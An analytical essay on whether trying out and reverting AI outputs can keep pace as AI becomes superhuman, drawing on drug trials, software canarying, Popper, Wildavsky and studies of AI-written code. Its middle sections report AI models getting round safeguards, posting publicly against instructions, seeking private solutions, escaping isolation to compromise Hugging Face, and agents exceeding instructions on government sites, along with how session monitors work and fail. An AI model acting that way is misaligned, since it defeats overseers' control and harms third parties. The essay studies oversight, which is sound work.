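# Whether trying out and reverting AI outputs can keep pace as AI becomes superhuman

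## What trial and revert means and what it replaces

Trial and revert means using something without first understanding why it works. People try it on a limited scale, watch what happens, and then expand its use or undo the change. Drug regulators and software engineers have long worked this way. The method matters for AI because AI systems now produce designs, programs, plans and discoveries that people cannot always check by reading them. An AI output is superhuman if no available human could have made it or can fully check it by inspection. The term describes the output, not the system that produced it, so a program without general intelligence could produce a superhuman chip layout.

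Something close to that has already happened with radio chips. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes an algorithm by Vinay Chenna, a PhD student at the University of Southern California. It divides a chip into a grid of pixels across up to seven layers of metal, starts from a plain shape such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It simulates the circuit after each change and undoes the change unless performance improves. A commercial foundry has manufactured the resulting designs, and they beat conventional ones. Chenna says "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and his professor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, cannot explain it either.

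Chenna's program uses guided random search and no neural network, so it is a borderline example of AI. But deep learning has also produced working designs that people don't understand. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton says of his team's AI-designed wireless chips that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

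A phone maker can find out whether such a chip makes its phones overheat without waiting for the explanation, which could take a long time. It can put the chip into a few thousand phones, compare them with phones that have the old chip, and go back to the old chip if the new one does badly.

### The six steps

The phone maker's procedure is a loop, and most of the vocabulary of the dispute belongs to one step of it or another.

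1. Propose. Someone, or some AI system, puts forward an output for use. The generation rate is the number of new outputs that arrive in this way per unit of time.
2. Expose a few. The owner puts the output to work in a small part of the place where it would eventually run. Exposure is how many people, machines or assets the output can affect while it is on trial.
3. Observe. The owner watches for signs of harm, ideally against a control group that still uses the old version. Observability is the chance that a harm the output would do at full scale shows up during the trial and that somebody recognises it.
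4. Trace. When something goes wrong, the owner works out whether the output caused it or whether something else did.
5. Decide. A person or an automatic rule chooses to continue, to stop, or to watch for longer.
6. Extend or revert. The owner either widens the exposure and returns to the third step, or withdraws the output. Reversibility is the degree to which withdrawal restores the earlier state, at what cost and within what time.

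A staged rollout repeats this loop several times, with more users or places at each stage and a decision between stages. Testing capacity is the number of trials that people and their tools can run, watch and judge per unit of time. Reaction time is the time from the start of a harm to its end, including the time it takes to notice the harm, trace its cause, decide what to do and revert.

Before the second step, an output is often run in a sandbox, a closed setting such as a simulator or an isolated computer, where it can't affect anything of value. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, gives an example from Google. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes programs and improves them by variation and selection, developed a new rule for Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It did this in a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads,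 and Google then deployed the rule across its whole fleet.

Failures in a sandbox do little harm, but a sandbox contains only what its builders put into it. A simulator built from old workloads, for example, can't test a system on a new kind of workload. Chenna's algorithm also tries and reverts changes inside a simulation, where it can undo a change by flipping a pixel back, but reverting the design after the chip is in a million phones requires a recall.

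### Reading, proving and trusting

The usual safeguard is inspection, in which a competent person reads through the output and understands why each part is there. A good inspector can catch a fault before anyone is exposed to it, even one that would surface once in ten years, and no short trial can match that. Full inspection is impossible by definition for superhuman outputs, and its slowness on ordinary outputs may turn out to matter just as much. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen, two engineers at the food-delivery kitchen company CloudKitchens, credit careful human inspection with keeping up the quality of code as AI writes more of it. They expect companies to want a lighter safeguard if the trend continues, and over 80% of CloudKitchens' service releases already go to a small share of traffic first.

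A proof about a program is a chain of logical steps from the program's text to a statement of what the program must do. A computer can check every step even when no human could follow the whole proof, so checking it doesn't require a person who understands the output. A proof also covers all possible inputs, while a trial covers only those that happen to turn up. The difficulty is stating formally what the output must do. This is easy for "this routine puts the list in order and loses no item", but nobody has a formal version of "this drug does not damage the liver". For physical devices such as a radio chip, the proof is about a model of the chip, which the actual chip may not match.

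Another option is to trust the maker. Trust takes almost no effort and works at any speed, and most people rely on it for most of their lives. But a maker's reputation usually rests on a record, which consists largely of earlier trials that other people ran. If the new product differs a great deal from the old ones, that record is weak evidence. This is the problem of transfer, the degree to which lessons from weaker systems or smaller trials hold for stronger systems or full use. With AI there are also two makers to trust, the company and the system, and the system's reliability may be what is in doubt.

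Trial and revert requires less than any of these methods. Its user only has to be able to tell a bad result from a good one and undo the bad one. The drawback is that someone is exposed to the output before anyone knows that it is safe. In practice people combine the methods, and a sensible owner would inspect and prove whatever they could, so the dispute is about the outputs that can't be checked in those ways.

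### Drugs and software

Societies already use this method more than they tend to notice. In the United States, a new drug goes through stages of testing in people, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator, describes in its *Step 3* guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People exposed | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
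| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | about 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these shares mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs entering the first phase get through all three. Researchers use the early phases to find a tolerable dose and check for acute side effects. The third phase is larger and longer, partly because the earlier ones can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA can stop a trial that puts participants at unreasonable risk, and monitoring continues after approval in a fourth phase with several thousand patients.

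*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out that FDA approval does not require knowing how a drug works. It gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug whose workings remain partly unclear decades after it entered trials. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) reviewed the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 and classed the mechanism of 49 of them, about one in twelve, as unclear. For the European Medicines Agency, the figure was 12 of 424.

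An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argues that society can live with poorly understood drugs because it demands thorough testing first, under perhaps the heaviest regulation of any technology outside nuclear power. The three phases of clinical trials alone can take more than six years. The example of drugs therefore doesn't justify relying on poorly understood technology in general.

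Software companies try out a change and decide whether to keep or revert it within days or hours. Engineers call this canarying, after the canaries miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. Testing beforehand is not enough because test environments differ from the live service and tests miss some situations. Google's reliability engineers assume that every new release may contain bugs (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*).

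Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If everyone gets the new version at once, 20% of all requests fail. If it handles only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Suppose the service handles a million requests an hour and the engineers take thirty minutes to react. In that time, 100,000 requests fail under the full release and 5,000 under the canary. Halving either the new version's share of traffic or the reaction time would halve the number of failed requests.

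But small exposure makes faults harder to notice. A rise of one percentage point in the error rate barely shows on a graph of the whole service, and becomes obvious only when engineers plot the new version's errors separately from the old version's. A canary run in a quiet hour can also miss performance faults, which typically appear under heavy load.

The need to trace each effect to a single release also limits the pace of trials. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals. A team that follows this advice and releases twenty times a day has at most 72 minutes for each trial. Part of the evaluation can be automated, and Communications of the ACM describes a central Google service that does this. After an evaluation, the release process may proceed, roll back or alert a human.

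The two precedents differ most in the last step, reverting. Reverting to the previous version of the software usually restores the service, though requests that failed in the meantime are not recovered. Taking a patient off a drug ends the exposure, but any injury may remain.

### Popper's piecemeal engineering

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument for changing things this way in his writing on politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry traces the argument through *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper opposed "utopian" engineering, which remodels a whole society to a blueprint. He recommended "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time, tests each change in practice, and keeps adjusting it based on its effects.

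Karl Popper gave an earlier version in a 1940 lecture, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints for a software audience. He says that if a reform of health insurance or of the arbitration courts goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult", which is a claim about stakes and reversibility. He also considered observability, arguing that even a benevolent dictator has trouble learning whether his measures work, because people under a dictator do not readily complain.

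Popper also attached conditions to the method. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted by Econlib, the piecemeal engineer avoids any reform so complex that he could no longer disentangle causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry likewise says that pursuing one goal at a time lets people see and correct the unintended effects of what they did. The lecture also addresses the objection that engineers plan entire factories from blueprints. It says they can do so only because they have already made the mistakes, and that large-scale planning works only within the range of that experience.

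The Econlib article observes that American health care grew through this kind of patching, with each fix creating the next problem, and that the result is flawed. It argues that patching works better for car makers because they get quick, accurate feedback under stable rules, while health care reformers get feedback that is late, missing or misleading. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, objects that many problems are intertwined, so solving one disturbs the others, and that a society that takes only small improving steps can get stuck where no small step helps, even with a better arrangement in sight.

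I worry less than I might about Alexander's low hill, because a superhuman design need not be a small step from the last one. Popper limited the size of the change, but trial and revert limits only the exposure, so its user may try a wholly unfamiliar design as long as few people depend on it. A control group can show that the new design did the harm, which is enough reason to withdraw it. But when everything changed at once, nobody learns which part was at fault, so the objection about feedback applies fully.

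### Speed, stakes and visibility

People now apply the same idea to whole AI systems, notably in OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps to learn from the use of each how to make the next one safe. The question is whether people can keep the harm from AI outputs small by trying them out and reverting the bad ones, even as the outputs become superhuman.

Speed is the most obvious worry. When AI produces outputs faster than they can be tested, the outputs either wait or go into use with a shorter trial or none. AI could also raise testing capacity, since AI systems can do much of the work of running and watching trials, so the outcome depends on whether testing capacity grows faster than the rate of output.

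The 5% canary is a low-stakes example because a failed web request does little harm. A trial on 5% of a country's power grid could do far more. The most extreme outcome is ruin, a loss that makes further trials impossible and that no number of earlier successes makes up for.

Whether harm will be visible may be the hardest of these to settle by argument. A harm can be rare, slow, or of a kind nobody thought to measure, and a two-week trial will miss a fault that first appears in the third week.

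## The argument for learning from use

The case for using AI gradually and learning from what happens comes down to five premises.

1. No test in advance foresees every failure.
2. Failures show themselves in limited use. (See *Whether harms show up in a trial*.)
3. People can stop a failure before it does intolerable damage. (This depends on their speed, for which see *Whether testing and reaction can be fast enough*, and on the stakes, for which see *How large a single error may be*.)
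4. Withdrawing the output restores the earlier state. (See *Whether an output can be undone*.)
5. The lessons carry over to the next, stronger output. (See *Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over*.)

The conclusion is that using outputs gradually is safer than waiting until someone understands them. If people fail to stop harm in time only because outputs arrive too fast, they could slow the outputs down, which *Slowing outputs to the speed of trials* covers.

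The higher the stakes, the closer to true the premises have to be. A failure does lasting harm if people miss it, stop it too late or cannot undo it. If noticing, stopping and undoing each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed for about 86% of failures. Roughly one failure in seven then does lasting harm, which is tolerable for a web service but not for a power grid.

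The argument also has a gap. Its conclusion compares use with waiting, but none of its premises cover the downsides of waiting. An output that nobody uses harms nobody, so waiting could be safer even if all five premises are true. The argument needs a further premise that waiting is itself dangerous, or that it doesn't bring the understanding people are waiting for. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for both claims long before anyone applied the idea to modern AI.

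### Trial without error

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He opposed the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that such a rule would forbid everything new and would have prevented the steam engine. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because someone has to rule out one imagined harm after another.

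On this view, waiting is dangerous because people make technology safer by learning from past errors. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, but their users run into the faults and later makers remove them. With fewer trials, people find fewer mistakes and more faults remain. Waiting also doesn't bring much understanding, because people anticipate risks from either experience or theory, and ruling out experience leaves them with only theory.

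Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory with two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm before it occurs, and resilience means learning from harm once it has occurred and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires knowing what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy would work, while resilience requires resources that help against almost any trouble, such as wealth, knowledge and the capacity to organize. People mostly lack the knowledge needed to anticipate harm from a superhuman output. An engineer who can't explain why a chip works will struggle to list the ways it might fail, let alone estimate how probable each one is.

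Wildavsky favored anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a sociologist's review of the book. When they lack either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

This rule sorts dangers by how well people understand them and leaves out how large they are. Wildavsky's earlier work did consider size. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Together, the two positions imply that anticipation is both necessary and impossible when a danger may be unrecoverable and nobody can predict it. Many people who fear superhuman AI think that it is a danger of this kind. Wildavsky's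 best answer to them is probably the advice, which Short quotes, to "sample the unknown in small doses", though this works only for things that come in small doses.

The small doses of risk also have to be separate from one another. Wildavsky held that a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. He mentioned in passing that a part and its backup must not fail together, a condition Short calls critical. He applied the same thinking to energy in the 1979 letter, where he favored a variety of sources and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He would presumably have had a similar worry about thousands of companies running on copies of one AI model, since a fault in the model would affect all of them at once. He also conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, which is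 the objection about speed.

Short accepts that people often have to take early risks for the sake of later safety, but he thinks Wildavsky's strong preference for resilience rests on questionable assumptions. Short argues that Wildavsky ignores thresholds beyond which recovery may be impossible, as with damage to the biosphere. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across society, which is little comfort to those who suffer from other people's errors. And he assumes that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn from mistakes, when companies and governments have often cut corners instead. Short would put more effort into basic science, because he suspects that people predict badly for lack of theory.

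The two also disagree about history. Society has become safer while new hazards kept arriving, and Wildavsky inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short counters that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists discovered through careful monitoring, and that health improved partly because governments acted in anticipation. Short seems to be right, and the heavily regulated drug trials are an example.

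AEI (2024), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The post objects that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. Wildavsky's argument is a fair objection to rules that prescribe particular measures in advance. It has much less force against a rule that requires companies to monitor their systems and be able to shut them down, because trial and error needs both.

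### GPT-2 and the continuous world

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI took a similar position on its own models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI said it would release weaker systems first and learn from them, so that people would seldom have only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would give people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. It would also provide quick feedback, which OpenAI preferred to planning without it because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

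OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a change in how the company thinks about AGI. OpenAI used to picture AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, people can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to call for, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous" world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

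The premise that lessons carry over thus depends on continuity, and OpenAI hedges that premise by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also acknowledges that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed without releasing the model itself. Releasing only the tools would prevent the model from misbehaving in public. But people would still have to find out whether the tools were safe, and they could not do so by inspection if the tools were superhuman.

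In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current systems, with precautions, but rejects the assumption that AI progress is continuous. He counts several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, as plausible jumps, and expects the important jumps to come later. Greater capability can both make a safety method stop working and make its failure far more dangerous, so the two may well happen at the same point. A company that waits for visible harm while capability grows exponentially will respond too late. He concludes that iterative deployment can be great if and only if the company uses it partly to figure out when to stop.

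Mowshowitz also reads GPT-2's release differently. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model right away, when nobody understood what the effects might be. OpenAI instead tested whether the model was harmful while it could still turn it off, which Mowshowitz sees as the point of iterative deployment, even though the effects turned out to be nil and the caution looks silly in hindsight. By the same logic, a company can responsibly be much bolder with a model it controls than with one it publishes for anyone to copy. This justification for a staged release is stronger than OpenAI's because it depends on being able to withdraw the model, which is valuable whether or not progress is continuous.

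### The pause and redeployment of July 2026

The strongest recent evidence for learning from use comes from a model that misbehaved inside OpenAI, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed limited internal use, which it monitored.

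In one case the company was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement, a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the small model near the end of training. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Restrictions should have blocked its outside access, but after an hour it got around them. Earlier models had been less persistent and had given up on posting.

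In another case, the model was working on a problem and tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model found a way round it and said so explicitly, both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still add up to something nobody would approve. Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time.

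OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access, rebuilt the safeguards, and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in actual use. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so OpenAI trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue, and it made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

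OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on the machine. It timed out before it ran, so the result was partly luck. A replay also may not reproduce the misbehavior, because the model's behavior is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would have stopped the original failure.

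OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks after the restart, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### How much one watched trial can prove

This case makes it hard to dispute that advance tests miss things. OpenAI's tests also missed the problem with a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. As Wildavsky would have predicted, OpenAI could write good tests for a persistent, long-running model only after watching one.

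The case is weaker evidence that failures become apparent. OpenAI's account includes only the failures that someone noticed. This model also announced that it was getting round a check, which made it easier to catch than a model that did not say so.

The damage was also easier to limit than it would be at full scale. The maker of the system was also its user, access was limited, monitoring was in place and the company could switch the model off. If people inside a company run 1,000 long sessions a day and the monitor pauses 1% of them, somebody has to examine ten. If the public runs 100 million sessions a day, the same monitor pauses a million. OpenAI's design has the user review paused sessions, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of users. But an ordinary customer who wants the work finished is likely to be a worse judge of a paused session than an AI researcher.

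Withdrawal had mixed results. OpenAI could end access to the model, and it quickly closed the speedrun submission, but by then several participants had seen the idea and used it. Six successive record submissions, which lowered the contest's best result from 3,030 training steps to 2,890, all cite the withdrawn submission. One came from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same contest. Opus had seen the post and built its contents into its entry.

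This did no harm, because the idea that got out was only a better way to train a small model. But OpenAI would have been no more able to recall a dangerous idea. Whether adopters can reverse their decision is also a central question in economic models of learning by adoption.

The case hardly tests the premise that lessons carry over, because OpenAI learned from one model and then repaired the same model. The dispute is about whether the lessons hold for a stronger model, and events at OpenAI in the following months were not very encouraging.

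According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in response. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incident is not a fair test of the safeguards it had built for the long-running model. It does illustrate Short's complaint about who is harmed by errors, because OpenAI's experiment harmed another company.

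A second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents did not appear to have disclosed nonpublic information in any of the incidents. The speedrun model had also publicly posted something it was not supposed to, though the agents may have run on a different model with different safeguards. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

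Each pause shows the method working, in that people noticed a failure and stopped. Yet within one summer OpenAI had to report an unwanted post in a contest and a break-in at another company. If lessons were carrying over fast enough to keep up with the models' growing abilities, we would expect the failures to get milder. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the tests differed so much.

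### When to change course

In 2023 OpenAI had also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, for instance because deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. It did not say how anyone would measure the balance or how far it would have to shift.

OpenAI responded more mildly to the events of 2026, keeping continuous deployment but with a delay and stricter conditions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By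 September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the rating. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, and then began the rollout within days.

A larger change followed at the end of that month, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. In Wildavsky's terms this is anticipation, and it applies before anyone outside the company has used the model.

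OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Like advance tests, a safety case covers only the failures its writers have thought of. OpenAI's guidelines therefore include investigating misalignment incidents, so even a safety case made in advance would draw on what had already gone wrong in use.

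## Whether testing and reaction can be fast enough

OpenAI was able to deal with its misbehaving model in July partly because it had one model to examine and few users to protect. People who rely on trying out AI outputs and reverting the bad ones would have to do the same for a great many outputs at once.

"Keeping pace" can mean that people have enough throughput to try all the outputs that arrive, or that they react quickly enough to stop a particular harm before it grows too large. A hospital that tries two new devices a year and can switch either off within a minute reacts quickly but has very little throughput. A web company that runs a thousand experiments a week and takes a month to notice a data leak has high throughput but reacts slowly.

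### How many trials must run at once

Little's law, a theorem about queues, states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For trials, this means:

trials running at once = generation rate × length of a trial

Suppose a company receives 40 outputs a week and tries each for six weeks. It has to run 240 trials at once. If AI raises the number of outputs to 400 a week, the company has to run 2,400.

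If the company can still run only 240 trials at once, it can try all 400 weekly outputs only by cutting each trial to 240/400 of a week, or about four days, and it will miss any harm that takes longer to appear. If it keeps the six-week trials, it can try only 40 outputs a week, which leaves nine in ten untried.

If the company holds the untried outputs until it can try them, they do no harm, but the queue grows by 360 a week and reaches almost 19,000 after a year. If it uses them untried, trial and revert protects people from only a tenth of what the AI produces. The company could also ask for fewer outputs, which *Slowing outputs to the speed of trials* covers.

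Testing time is more limited when outputs share a system, because their trials can disturb each other and may have to run one at a time. If a team that runs one canary at a time goes from 20 releases a day to 200, the time available for each trial falls from 72 minutes to about seven.

None of this is a problem if testing capacity also rises tenfold. Software is the best place to check whether it does, because AI already writes much of the code and every change leaves a record.

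### AI-written software

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and found that AI use increased both throughput and instability. Its measure of instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that teams make only because something broke. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI to more instability and lower throughput, so teams have apparently learned to produce faster with AI but not yet to do it safely. DORA counts recovery time after a failed release as part of throughput, so readers can't tell from the overall result whether teams also got faster at reverting.

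The report's foreword describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback and loosely connected software became 20% to 30% more productive with AI. Teams that depended on slow, tightly connected systems gained little or nothing. This suggests that slow testing sometimes limits how much teams produce instead of letting untested work through.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses companies' engineering records, covering 22,000 developers over two years. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Completed tasks that involved code rose by 210% per team. The median review time for pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code) rose fivefold, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%.

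So some changes waited longer and others skipped the check, as the arithmetic implies. Quality also fell, with bugs per developer rising by 54% and the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripling. Among the roughly one in ten teams with release data, weekly releases fell by about 11%, even though those teams were writing more code. Merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16%, compared with 98% in Faros's 2025 study (a figure often misattributed to DORA). Faros suspects that slow reviews explain the difference, but the two studies cover different sets of companies.

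Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about what they aren't measuring. It had no comparison group of teams that kept their AI use constant, so its figures include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years. It also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, omitting those that stayed flat. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

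Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA concludes that AI magnifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses, so well-run organizations benefit most. Faros found the same deterioration in companies that had been performing well before AI. If Faros is right, the practices that made testing work at human speed will not be enough.

Studies of open-source projects are more favorable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, most of them from five AI coding agents and the rest from humans working on some of the same projects, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. Developers reverted 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from humans, and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

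These percentages are rough. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later changes to the same file, which misses code that someone rewrote without saying so. Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents mostly get repetitive, well-structured work. In its comparison of 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans, the agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely.

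Another way to judge code is by how long it lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 649,000 lines of code in 215 projects. When every pull request had equal weight, a line from an agent was 17% less likely than a human's line to be modified at any given time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when every line had equal weight, which let a few huge pull requests dominate.

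In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how far such results depend on the method. Code from agents that a developer supervises almost always lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. In one set of 22 versions, 15 showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code when the analysis treated every line as independent. Only three did when it allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which agent code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes, though the bug-fix result depended on what counted as a fix.

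Differences in review may explain why AI code was about as good as human code in these studies while incidents tripled at the companies in the Faros data. The open-source studies looked at code that project members had agreed to merge, mostly in 2025 and usually after some kind of review, so they provide little evidence about code that nobody checks. The Faros companies were merging more code without review, and their developers were submitting larger changes, which are harder to check.

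An agent can be more reliable than human programmers and still create more faults to clean up if it makes many more changes. Suppose a team replaces 100 human changes with 1,000 from an agent as reliable as Codex. At Kraishan's rates, the number of reverts rises from about 12 to 61, and someone has to notice and trace each fault. Kraishan sees human review as the emerging bottleneck, and Rahman and colleagues found that humans still make most of the modifications to agent-written code.

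### Untested hypotheses and unfixed flaws

Scientists have a similar queue of untested hypotheses. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI outputs. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI.

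Science can't run enough trials to test every hypothesis, so it leaves some untested, which is the safer way to cope because an untested hypothesis doesn't hurt anyone. It has little choice, since a chemist can't sell a drug that nobody has made, and a regulator won't approve one that nobody has tried in people. But a programmer with a full review queue can usually merge code without reviewing it.

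Repairing security flaws tests the later steps of the loop, since someone has to confirm each flaw and then fix it. Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's running count (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94% as real. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step".

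The next queue is at the projects. A message on Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves Anthropic's earlier count from May.

| Flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, so maintainers did speed up, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The comparison isn't exact because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some of the reports are also wrong or too minor to fix.

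Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a different count from the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 fixes by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's numbers and found that they supported only part of it. Cornelißen also notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's model to find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, and that none of those fixes appear in the ledger.

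Anthropic has tried to get around its bottleneck by sending 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside review. It also offers regular free scans to any project that joins, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This moves work from paid reviewers to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

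The slow repairs do not seem to have done much damage so far. VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had used one of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and the flaws existed before anyone found them. But known, unpatched flaws become more dangerous as attackers get AI that can find them too.

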